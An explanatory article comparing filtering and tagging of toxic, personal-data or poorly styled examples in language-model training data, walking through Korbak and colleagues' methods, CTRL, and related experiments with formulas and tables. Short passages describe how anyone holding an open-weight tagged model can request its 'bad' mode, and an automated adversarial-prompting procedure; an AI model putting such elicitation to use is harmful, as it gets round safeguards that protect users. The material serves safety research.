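# Filtering versus tagging undesirable behavior in imitation training data

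## What filtering and tagging do to a model that learns by imitation

Filtering and tagging are two ways of handling undesirable examples in the data that a model learns to imitate. Filtering means removing the bad examples before training, while tagging means keeping them, labeling each example in the data as good or bad, and later asking the trained model for only the good kind. The examples may be web pages, captioned photographs or recordings of a robot arm, and what counts as bad varies with them. It might be an insult, a stranger's home address or a cup that the arm drops.

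Filtering and tagging are needed because of how imitation training works. A language model receives text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual tokens gives the probability of the whole document. Developers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and train the model to make that sum as large as possible over the whole corpus. The procedure doesn't check whether a document is true or decent. As a result, models learn falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code from internet text, according to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023).

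Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, 50 of them toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Let q be the share of a model's documents that are toxic. The log-probability of the corpus then contains the term 50 log q + 950 log(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.05. With natural logarithms, this term is −198.5 at q = 0.05 and −239.8 at q = 0.01, so training pushes a model with q = 0.01 back up toward 5%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that a model that has had only this kind of training approximates the distribution of its training text, and that the best possible one would match it.

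Most of the imitation happens in pretraining, the long first stage, when developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples to produce what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model. Post-training adjusts the base model in shorter stages, which include supervised fine-tuning (more imitation, on smaller, selected datasets) and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. A developer can filter or tag data in either pretraining or post-training.

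Both methods require deciding which examples are bad. A pretraining corpus is too large for people to read, so developers use a classifier, a program that scores each example for the unwanted property. The classifier may be a neural network or something much simpler. The toxicity filters that Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) survey in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* are mostly hand-written rules and simple classifiers that count short word sequences. The developer also has to pick a threshold, the score at which an example counts as bad. For its filtered model, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) removed every document with a harm rating of 3 or more. Korbak and colleagues instead set the threshold at a percentile of the scores in their corpus, which fixes in advance how much they remove.

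### The training objective, written three ways

Let x be a document, p the probability that the model gives it, s(x) the document's score (high for good documents) and t the threshold. In slightly simplified form, the objectives that Korbak and colleagues wrote down look like this. Plain imitation maximizes, summed over all documents,

$$L_{\text{plain}}(x) = \log p(x)$$

Filtering keeps the same expression for good documents and sets it to zero for the rest:

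$$L_{\text{filtered}}(x) = \log p(x) \ \text{ if } s(x) \ge t, \qquad 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Filtering gives a document zero weight in training, which in practice means the developer deletes the file. Training doesn't penalize the model for producing the filtered document. The document's probability falls only because probabilities must add up to one and training raises the probability of other documents.

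Conditional training, the method behind tagging, puts a tag c in front of the document, "good" if s(x) ≥ t and "bad" otherwise, and trains the model on the tag and the text together:

$$L_{\text{conditional}}(x) = \log p(c, x) = \log p(c) + \log p(x \mid c)$$

The term log p(c) teaches the model how common each tag is. The term log p(x | c) teaches it what sort of text follows each tag, which the developer uses at generation time by supplying the tag "good" and having the model continue from it. The tag is usually a control token, a special symbol that ordinary text does not contain.

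Korbak and colleagues found that the method worked substantially better with a tag before each sentence (or line of code) than with one tag per document. But a model trained this way can generate a tag itself partway through a text, and if it generates the "bad" tag, the text that follows will match it. Korbak and colleagues therefore set the probability of the bad tag to zero during generation. They also left the tags off a random 1% of sentences, which slightly improved the model's general ability, probably because it stayed familiar with text without tags.

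### One corpus, counted through

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 documents are toxic. Suppose the classifier flags 40 of those and, by mistake, 20 harmless ones. Classifiers for real corpora also make both kinds of error. Filtering removes the 60 flagged documents and leaves 940, of which 10 are toxic. Tagging keeps all 1,000 and labels the 60 "bad" and the other 940 "good". If each model fits its data perfectly, its output has the same composition as the documents it imitates.

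| Model and request | Documents it imitates | Toxic ones among them | Toxic share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Filtered | 940 | 10 | 1.06% |
| Tagged, asked for "good" | 940 | 10 | 1.06% |
| Tagged, asked for "bad" | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| Tagged, free to choose its own tag | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The filtered model and the tagged model asked for "good" come out the same, and Bayes' rule shows that this is no accident of the numbers. The probability of a document given the good tag is

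$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

Here P(good) is 0.94, and P(good | x) is 1 for a document that the classifier passed and 0 for one that it flagged. Conditioning on "good" therefore divides each passed document's probability by 0.94 and sets each flagged document's probability to zero, which gives exactly the distribution of the filtered corpus. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same reweighting for agents that learn from recorded actions. Their tag is the total reward that the recorded run went on to collect. When the agent is conditioned on a high reward, its probability of taking an action is the action's frequency in the recordings multiplied by a factor for how well the action predicts that reward.

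So with one tag per document, unlimited data and no prompt, filtering and tagging lead to the same good output. The 10 toxic documents that the classifier missed stay in the filtered corpus, and under tagging they get the good tag, so conditioning on that tag doesn't exclude them. Only a better classifier or a stricter threshold lowers the 1.06%, and a stricter threshold also flags more harmless documents. Even a clean corpus doesn't guarantee clean output, at least where the bad examples are false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model should still generate some errors even if its training text contains none.

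### Where the two methods can come apart

Real corpora are finite and people write prompts, so filtering and tagging can differ in four ways: what the model learns from the flagged examples, how much data remains, how the model handles prompts unlike the good data, and whether the model has a bad mode that someone can ask for.

Besides toxicity, the 60 flagged documents contain grammar, facts, slang and examples of insults, which are useful to a model that must later recognize insults. A filtered model never sees these documents, while a tagged model learns from all of them. Because the tagged model uses the same parameters for both tags, something it learned under "bad" can improve what it writes under "good". Brandfonbrener and colleagues make the point formally for recorded actions. An agent that copies only the best fraction ρ of N recorded runs learns from ρN of them, while an agent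 conditioned on reward learns from all N. They also note a drawback, which is that the conditioned agent has to learn how to behave at every level of reward. This may take a larger model and cancel part of the gain. On their account, conditioning should do better when the poor runs still carry useful information about how to act, and otherwise there is no particular reason to expect it to. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) groups conditional and filtered imitation with a third method, weighted imitation, in which each recorded action counts more or less according to how much better it did than expected.

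Because the two tags share parameters, bad habits can spread between them just as good ones can, and the model may behave badly even when the developer supplies the good tag. This is called leakage, and the perfect-fit calculation doesn't account for it. Sometimes the developer also wants the model to stay ignorant of what the flagged examples contain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text from pretraining data as a stand-in for a subject that a developer might not want a model to know. Tagging starts at a disadvantage for this purpose because the model still learns from the flagged examples.

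The loss of data should matter little if the classifier flags only a small part of the corpus. Developers usually fix the number of training tokens beforehand, so a filtered model repeats some of the remaining data, making 1.06 passes instead of one in the example. The stronger of the two filters in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the filtered models needed slightly more than one pass to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered one. Wang and colleagues report that Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same data do only trivial harm compared with fresh data. By that measure, if the unfiltered model would make one pass, a filter could discard three quarters of the corpus before repetition became a serious worry.

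Repeating the remaining data restores the number of tokens, but not the subjects or dialects lost with the flagged documents. Removing single tokens instead of whole documents helps. Rathi and Radford found that it suppressed medical ability just as well and did less damage to other abilities. Filtering can also leave too little data in fields where good examples are the minority. A robot developer who keeps only the best runs may keep very few, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that in the worst case the useful fraction ρ shrinks exponentially with the length of the task.

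Prompts are where intuition most often goes wrong. An untagged model that has to continue somebody else's text must first work out what kind of text it is. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{f} p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, f)\; p(f \mid \text{text})$$

where f is the kind, say an encyclopedia article or a forum post. Whoever writes the prompt controls p(f | text), and a few sentences in the manner of a forum can tip the model into writing like one. A tag supplies f directly, and the guess drops out of the equation.

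Filtering removes most of the bad text that the model could imitate, but the model still has to guess how to continue when a user types something abusive. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, argue that a model whose training data contained nothing unsafe has never learned to steer away from unsafe input. In the 1,000-document corpus the problem is worse, because the only abusive openings left are in the 10 documents that the classifier missed, and those documents presumably stay abusive.

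Tagging whole documents does not obviously help. Nearly all documents that open with abuse carry the bad tag, so the pairing the developer will rely on, an abusive opening under a good tag, occurs in training only in the same 10 misses, and the model has to extrapolate. Tagging single sentences works better, because many documents contain a civil reply to an insult, and the model trains on that reply with "good" in front of it. This is probably one reason the finer tags worked better for Korbak and colleagues, although a user's text can still weaken the effect of a tag that sits in the same stream of tokens. Castillo and colleagues extend the two tags to 844 features of the upcoming text and feed them in through a separate part of the network that the text cannot write to. Their model resisted adversarial prompts that overcame prompt-based steering in comparable models.

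The bottom half of the table shows that the tagged model produces toxic text 67% of the time when asked for "bad", about thirteen times as often as the plain model trained on uncleaned data. Tagging ties the bad behavior to a label, so anyone who controls the tag can call it up. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent this by fixing the tag itself, but users of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, choose the tag themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from more than 100 conference participants, notes that users of such models can trivially disable external safeguards. It rates curation of the training data as a state-of-the-art way to keep a model benign after others have modified it, but adds that researchers do not yet know for which capabilities curation works. A filtered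 model has no bad tag to ask for, but it was still trained on the 10 documents the filter missed, and anyone with the parameters can train it further on the material the filter removed.

### Correcting later, and rewriting

A developer can also leave the bad examples in untagged and correct the model in post-training, either by rewarding better answers or by "unlearning", which suppresses a capability the model has already acquired. Another option is to rewrite the bad text. Tan and colleagues had a stronger model replace the unsafe continuation of a document with a safe one. They kept the unsafe opening so that the model being trained would get practice at turning away from it.

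Developers combine these methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered pornographic and personal material out of the pretraining corpus and then added safety post-training.

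## Control codes, from CTRL to PaLM 2

Researchers first tagged pretraining text to control the style and topic of a model's output, and only later to keep it clean. An early example is Salesforce's CTRL, which Keskar, McCann and colleagues presented in *CTRL* (2019). With 1.63 billion parameters, it was then the largest publicly released language model. They trained it on 140 GB of text, including Wikipedia in four languages, old books, Amazon reviews, news, posts from 45 subreddits (topic forums on Reddit) and web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

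Keskar and colleagues cut this corpus into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and began each one with a control code, a tag that names the source. Even a passage from the middle of a novel began with "Books". Forum posts got codes such as "Horror" (for the subreddit r/nosleep) and "Legal" (for r/legaladvice). Some sources had a second layer of codes. A review had its star rating, a forum post had markers for title and text, and a web page had its address. These extra codes appeared only where they applied, usually at the start of a document. The 844 features that Castillo and colleagues fed into their 2026 model are a much finer version of the same idea.

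Changing the code changes how CTRL continues the same words. After "A knife", the Horror code produced a scene with a scream and a spider, while the Reviews code produced a four-star review by someone whose husband cuts his own meat. After "My neighbor is", the Relationships code produced a complaint about rude neighbors, and the Legal code produced a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool. CTRL could also write from codes alone. Given a rating of 5.0, it wrote a review praising a hair product, and given 1.0, it wrote one calling a purchase a waste of money.

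Web addresses gave the finest control because users could invent them. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The article was about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. The 2007 article is wrong, since Gordon Brown had replaced Blair that June. The code moves the text toward what such a page would probably contain, whether or not it is true. All of this evidence consists of printed samples, and they did not measure how often a code has its intended effect.

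### Using the codes to classify text

A model that can write in the manner of a given source can also estimate which source a text resembles. By Bayes' rule, for a text x and a code c,

$$P(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, P(c)$$

To compute this, one runs the text through the model once with each code and multiplies the token probabilities to get p(x | c). One then multiplies p(x | c) by the prior P(c), the probability of the code before one sees the text, and rescales the results to add up to one. The prior has to come from outside CTRL. The model doesn't learn how common each source is, because its training objective contains log p(x | c) but not the log p(c) term in Korbak and colleagues' objective. Keskar and colleagues tried using each source's share of the training data as the prior, but the big sources crowded out the rest, so they gave every source the same prior.

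The choice of prior can matter a great deal. In the earlier corpus, 60 documents are tagged "bad" and 940 are tagged "good". If the model assigns a text 20 times as much probability under "bad" as under "good", the probability that the text is bad is 20/21, or 95%, with equal priors. With the corpus shares as priors, it is 0.06 × 20 / (0.06 × 20 + 0.94), or 56%. A model with toxicity tags can therefore also serve as a toxicity classifier, although it learned from the original classifier's labels and will tend to repeat its mistakes.

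CTRL's attributions were often sensible. The top three sources for "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." were the subreddits on legal advice, personal finance and frugal living. But the attributions were also fragile. "Global warming is a lie." was attributed first to r/unpopularopinion and then to r/conspiracy, but without the full stop the top source was r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations. The subreddit r/science was among the top three sources both for that sentence and for "Global warming is a real phenomenon." Keskar and colleagues warn that the method measures how strongly a text is associated with a source, not whether the text is true.

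### Toxicity tags against clean data in 2020

None of CTRL's codes marks text as good or bad, but some sources are cleaner than others, so the code for a clean source might serve as a rough quality tag. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *RealToxicityPrompts*, along with tags made for the purpose. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had models continue the first half 25 times, in up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Their main measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. This measure is demanding, because even if each continuation had only an independent 2.6% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 0.48.

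With no prompt, CTRL produced much less toxic text under its Wikipedia code than under its code for general web pages. Prompting it with a dozen words of someone else's text removed most of that advantage. Toxicity probability was 0.44 with the Wikipedia code and 0.50 with the web code for harmless prompts, and 0.82 and 0.85 for toxic ones.

Gehman and colleagues then directly compared training on clean data with training on toxicity tags. They started with the smallest version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model, and trained it further on about 150,000 web documents. They trained one copy on only non-toxic documents and another on a random sample with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token in front of each document. In the test, they gave the copy trained with tags the "non-toxic" token with every prompt.

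| Toxicity probability | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Further training on non-toxic text only | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Further training with tags, asked for "non-toxic" | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

Training on clean data reduced toxicity far more than tagging did, and neither method much harmed the model's ability to predict web text. But the two copies had very different standards of cleanliness. The non-toxic documents were the cleanest 2% of the corpus, with an average toxicity score of 0.021. The tagged copy learned from ordinary documents, few of which are toxic, since only the most toxic 2% of the corpus scores 0.497 or higher. If Gehman and colleagues tagged documents at 0.5, the cut-off they used for prompts, then about 98% of the sample carried the "non-toxic" token. By the Bayes' rule argument, a model that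 conditions perfectly on such a token imitates the ordinary corpus minus its most toxic 2%, which is nearly the whole corpus. The experiment therefore shows that very clean data helps, but not that filtering beats tagging at the same threshold. The tags were also introduced only after GPT-2 had finished pretraining.

### Tagging from the start of pretraining

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA added toxicity tags to pretraining data. They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on 96 million or 150 million samples of 2,000 tokens, and later added models with 8.3 billion parameters. They scored every sample with Perspective API and tried two kinds of tag. A later study on 4chan posts used both kinds as baselines.

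The first method, MEDA, puts one of two fixed lines of metadata in front of the sample: "toxicity: 0.1" for samples that score below 0.1 and "toxicity: 0.5" for those at 0.5 or above. Prabhumoye and colleagues describe this as adding the raw toxicity score, but when they tried the real scores to two decimal places, toxicity probability fell by only 7%. The second method, INST, uses a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." Samples between the two thresholds got no tag, and neither did a random part of the rest, so that the models would also train on plain text. About 79% of samples stayed untagged under MEDA and 65% under INST.

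For comparison, they trained a filtered model, replacing the samples that scored 0.5 or more (4.14% of the corpus) with other, non-toxic samples. The table gives toxicity probability on Gehman and colleagues' prompts for models trained on 150 million samples.

| Model and request | 357 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Filtered | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
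| MEDA, no tag supplied | 0.31 | 0.34 | not trained |
| INST, no tag supplied | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| MEDA, asked for non-toxic | 0.17 | 0.16 | not trained |
| INST, asked for non-toxic | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The 54% (MEDA) and 61% (INST) reductions that Prabhumoye and colleagues emphasize are averages over the two smaller model sizes, and they hold only when the prompt begins with the non-toxic tag. When the prompt lacked the tag, MEDA and INST improved on the plain model by 5% to 13%, compared with 16% to 19% for filtering. These results favor filtering for developers who cannot be sure that every prompt will include the tag.

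With the tag supplied, INST beat filtering by a wide margin, the reverse of the 2020 result. The difference in thresholds probably explains much of this, since the method with the stricter definition of "good" did better in both experiments. In the INST experiment, the filter removed only samples scoring 0.5 or above, whereas the non-toxic tag went only to samples below 0.1, roughly the cleanest third of the corpus. Asking for that tag is therefore closer to filtering at 0.1 than at 0.5.

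Prabhumoye and colleagues tried stricter filters on their smallest setup. Filtering reduced toxicity probability by 18.5% at the original threshold, 30.8% at 0.4, and 36.8% at 0.35, compared with 59.3% for INST. They went no lower because they would have struggled to find enough clean text to replace what they removed. Tagging has an advantage here because the developer can set a very strict standard for the good tag and still train on the whole corpus.

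The share of clean samples tagged also matters. With a 357-million-parameter model and 150 million samples, tagging 11% of the clean samples cut toxicity probability by 27%, tagging half cut it by 48%, and tagging 90% cut it by 60%. These figures are again for prompts that include the tag. Without it, tagging 90% of the clean samples mostly did a little worse than tagging half.

They tested usefulness in three ways:

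- **General ability:** five benchmarks on completing passages, drawing inferences and common sense. Every method stayed within about 1.5% of the plain model.
- **Recognizing bias:** four tasks, such as deciding whether a post is offensive, with 32 worked examples in the prompt. At the two smaller sizes, filtering improved the average score by 2.5%, MEDA by 1.4% and INST by 1.3%.
- **Writing from data:** turning structured facts into sentences. The non-toxic tag did no consistent harm.

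The bias result is weaker than it looks. The smaller models scored between roughly 50 and 57 on area under the curve, where guessing earns 50, so their scores can't be used to tell whether a training method damages a model's ability to do the task. The 8.3-billion-parameter models are more informative: the plain model scored 54.7, the filtered one 61.0 and INST 61.7, so neither method had removed the model's ability to recognize offensive text. Replacing the removed samples may have helped the filter. When Prabhumoye and colleagues deleted whole toxic documents from a smaller model's data without replacing them, its bias score fell by 8%.

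Google also reported using control tokens against toxicity in PaLM 2, its 2023 large language model. According to *Dolma* (2024), which introduced an open corpus of three trillion tokens, Google named Perspective API as its classifier but did not give the threshold or the unit of text it scored, and described the control tokens in too little detail. The results of the 2020 and 2023 comparisons depended on the threshold, and the unit can matter as well. Prabhumoye and colleagues cut toxicity probability by 16% when they filtered 2,000-token samples and by less than 5% when they filtered whole documents, although in the second case they also did not replace the removed text. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell how strict a standard Google used for PaLM 2's control tokens.

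### Models that run without their tags

Most people who use a language model don't put a tag in front of their question. Two studies from 2025 examine how tagged pretraining affects a model when the prompt has no tag. Both use general metadata, such as a text's source, rather than a judgment about quality.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the web domain (for example, en.wikipedia.org) in front of every document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, which they call a cooldown. They trained the model to predict only the document, not the domain. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without domains on the same amount of data. Without domains, it took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7,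 so adding them reduced the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues saw gains at every size from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though they trained each model only once.

Without the cooldown, a model that saw addresses throughout training scored just 50.3 when tested without them. Mixing in 10% plain documents from the start raised the score to 56.4, nearly as good as the cooldown. This supports Prabhumoye and colleagues' choice to leave most samples untagged.

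The addresses helped even when they had no meaning: Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string and again got 56.7. Learning which documents belong together seems to be enough, though it is still unclear why that makes training more efficient. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn by itself to give more weight to useful sources.

The model also kept responding to addresses after the cooldown. On a test of common-sense questions without worked examples, it scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Starting from the Wikipedia address made toxic output several times less likely than in a plain model with no address, without needing a toxicity classifier to tag the data. But Gao and colleagues measured toxicity with only the address in the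 prompt. CTRL's Wikipedia code had also worked well without a prompt, and it lost most of its effect once Gehman and colleagues added one.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a case in which metadata seriously harms models. They used artificial languages to know exactly what the metadata revealed. Each sentence starts as a single symbol, which rules expand over five levels into a string of final symbols. Each level has two possible rule sets, making 2⁵ = 32 grammars, and the metadata identifies the rule sets used at the first level, the first three or all five. Half of the training sentences carried the metadata and half carried blanks. In the test, the models had to complete a sentence grammatically from its opening, without metadata.

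| Levels named in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

After a five-token prompt, the models trained with three or five levels of metadata almost never finished a sentence correctly. Both recovered with longer prompts, where the models with one or three levels did somewhat better than the model trained without metadata. The model with all five levels showed no clear gain at any prompt length. The average error in predicting the next token, measured without metadata, was practically the same for all four models, so this usual measure of training progress would not have revealed these differences.

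Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting prediction into two steps, much as Castillo and colleagues do. The model infers what kind of text the prompt is, then continues it accordingly. Training with metadata gives good practice at the second step but less at the first, because the metadata often identifies the kind of text at the start. When a prompt is long, the kind is easy to infer, and the extra practice at continuing improves the prediction. When a prompt is short, the model infers the kind poorly. Higuchi and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models with three or five levels of metadata, and by 50 or 100 tokens most of the gap to the model without metadata had closed.

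This fits Gao and colleagues' benchmark gains, since they put five worked examples before most of their test questions, which gave the model plenty of evidence about the kind of text. The two groups also arranged the untagged data differently. Higuchi and colleagues mixed it in throughout and did not try a final phase without metadata, which might repair the damage. The row with a single level is probably the most relevant to toxicity tags, since a good or bad tag also carries only one binary fact. In that row, the short prompt did almost no harm.

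## Five ways to use feedback in pretraining, compared directly

Gehman et al. and Prabhumoye et al. each compared filtering with tagging. The method with the stricter definition of good text did better both times, so neither comparison shows which method is better in itself. Korbak et al. tuned the threshold separately for each method and added three methods that neither delete nor tag text. All five methods use feedback, an automatic score for each piece of training text. Korbak et al. pretrained models from scratch with each method and with plain imitation, for three goals.

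The models were small even for 2023. They had 124 million parameters (the size of the smallest GPT-2) and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. For the first two goals, the text was a sample of 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public mixture of web pages, books and papers. For the third, it was 1.5 million Python files.

The first goal was non-toxic text. A classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic. The second was text without personal data. A program called Scrubadub counted items such as email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers, and names of people, places and organizations, and the score was the number of items per character. The third was Python code that follows PEP8, the language's style guide. A checker counted the violations per character on each line.

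The personal-data score counts names even when they aren't private. A sentence about Napoleon in Paris contains two items, so a model that does well on this score has partly learned to avoid names. Korbak and colleagues also scored the models' output with the same programs that had scored the training data, so their results measure how well each method taught a model to produce text that those programs score well, even where the programs are mistaken.

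### The five methods

For filtering, Korbak and colleagues averaged the sentence scores in each document, deleted the documents with the worst averages, and repeated the rest until the model had seen 3.32 billion tokens. For conditional training, they marked nearly every sentence or line of code with one of two tags. CTRL's control codes work in much the same way, but there are more of them and each applies to a much longer passage.

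The other three methods also keep all the text, but instead of adding tags, they change what the model learns from each sentence. In the formulas below, x_i is the i-th sentence of a document, x_ij is its j-th token, and s(x_i) is its score, which is 0 for a flawless sentence and negative for a bad one.

Unlikelihood training imitates the good sentences and pushes down the probability of the tokens in the bad ones:

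$$L_{\text{UL}} = \sum_{i:\, s(x_i) > t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \; + \; \alpha \sum_{i:\, s(x_i) \le t} \; \sum_j \log\bigl(1 - p(x_{ij} \mid \text{earlier tokens})\bigr)$$

α sets the weight of the penalty. Filtering only keeps training from raising the probability of bad text, whereas unlikelihood training lowers it. The penalty is largest for tokens to which the model assigns high probability. For example, log(1 − p) is −2.3 for a token with probability 0.9 and only −0.01 for a token with probability 0.01. This can damage the model, because a toxic sentence consists mostly of ordinary words, and words such as "you" and "are" may be the most likely tokens in it.

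Reward-weighted regression imitates every sentence, but bad sentences count for less:

$$L_{\text{RWR}} = \sum_i e^{\,s(x_i)/\beta}\, \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A spotless sentence has a weight of 1, and β controls how quickly the weight falls as the score gets worse.

Advantage-weighted regression compares the score with what the model expected. A second output of the network, V, learns to predict the sentence's score at every token, and the weight becomes

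$$e^{\,(s(x_i) - V_{ij})/\beta}$$

Advantage-weighted regression gives extra weight to text that scores higher than the model predicted from the preceding text. Suppose β is 1 and a civil sentence scores −0.01. After an insult, where the model predicted −0.3, the sentence gets a weight of e^0.29, or 1.34. After other civil sentences, where the model predicted −0.01, its weight is 1. Reward-weighted regression would give it a weight of 0.99 in both places.

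### Output without a prompt

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 short samples from each model without a prompt, except that the tagged models started from a "good" tag. Average toxicity was 0.0141 for the plain model and 0.0011 for the model with conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. The worst samples were also less toxic with conditional training.

Filtering was a strong second overall, coming first or second on all three goals and beating conditional training on PEP8. The paper's text reports the better PEP8 score for filtering, although a figure caption calls conditional training strictly optimal there. Filtering may have done better because coding style belongs more to a whole file than to a line. Whether a line breaks PEP8 can depend on the lines before it, and a filter that selects whole files selects the work of careful programmers. Scores for both conditional training and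 filtering were still improving when training ended.

Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot but barely helped with personal data or PEP8. The two weighted methods helped only slightly on any goal. For reward-weighted regression, the settings largely explain this. Korbak and colleagues used β = 1 on toxicity, so a sentence that was certainly toxic still counted 37% as much as a clean one. They used β = 10 on the other two goals. At that setting, a sentence with one personal item in every 20 characters has a weight of e^−0.005, or 0.995, so the method is almost the same as plain imitation.

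### What the methods cost in ability

To measure general ability, Korbak and colleagues took 4,096 passages written by GPT-3, a far larger OpenAI model, and computed

$$D = \text{average of } \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x)}{p(x)}$$

The measure is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and GPT-3, which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. For code, the comparison model was OpenAI's Codex. Conditional training gave the best trade-off between keeping this divergence low and reducing bad text. Filtering had the largest divergence penalty on the tasks involving personal data and PEP8, Python's style guide.

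The penalty doesn't exactly measure lost ability. GPT-3's text mentions people and places, so a model that has learned to avoid names will assign that text a lower probability. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favors models trained the same way as GPT-3, and that a model can diverge from GPT-3 without getting worse at anything useful.

Korbak and colleagues tested the code models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts passed. Only filtering matched plain training, even though the filtered model had diverged the most from Codex. Conditional training was no better than filtering or the two weighted methods, which is an exception to the paper's general claim that conditional training preserves ability. The differences may be partly noise, since the reward-weighted model trained on almost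 the plain objective and still fell short of the plain model.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, conditional training did slightly better than plain training. Most of the other methods did worse, and unlikelihood training did very badly on the toxicity version.

Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-data models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table also lists the batch size, the number of pieces of text a model processes before each parameter update.

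| Method | GLUE average, toxicity models | Batch size | GLUE average, personal-data models | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 | 64 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 | 64 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 | 64 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 1,024 | 72.7 | 64 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 1,024 | 70.1 | 64 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so the reward-weighted toxicity model had learned little useful for these tasks. But both weighted toxicity models used a batch size of 1,024, which, for a fixed number of tokens, gives a sixteenth as many parameter updates as a batch size of 64. At the smaller batch size, the same two methods came close to plain training or slightly beat it. Korbak and colleagues chose batch sizes by training loss, so the large batches may have suited these objectives, but the table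 can't separate the effect of weighting from that of batch size.

Conditional training and filtering differ by about one point or less in both columns. The standard deviations, mostly between 0.5 and 0.9, come from repeating the fine-tuning, not the pretraining. The GLUE scores therefore give little reason to prefer conditional training over filtering.

Conditional training reduced the variety of vocabulary across samples, and filtering did so to a lesser degree. Models trained with the other three methods kept that variety but repeated words slightly more often within a sample. None of the models collapsed into repetitive text.

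The low threshold probably contributed to the damage from unlikelihood training on toxicity. The training penalized every sentence with a toxicity probability of 0.00078 or more, which likely includes many harmless ones. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, used unlikelihood training much more sparingly. They continued pretraining OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, for 4 billion tokens, roughly 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They penalized only sentences that their classifier scored above 0.99, because a wider penalty had slightly degraded the model.

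Even so, the model got worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was 17.9, compared with 17.2 for a model trained on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences. On the ordinary pretraining corpus, the two models had equal perplexity. The penalty apparently moved the model away from Reddit's writing style as well as its insults.

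### Ten rounds of adversarial prompts

A model can write clean text unprompted and still respond badly to a hostile prompt. To test for this, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an instruction-following OpenAI model, write prompts meant to provoke each kind of bad output. They scored each prompt by how badly the target model responded to it on average. Higher-scoring prompts were more likely to serve as examples when InstructGPT wrote the next 20. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole procedure ten times for each model and goal.

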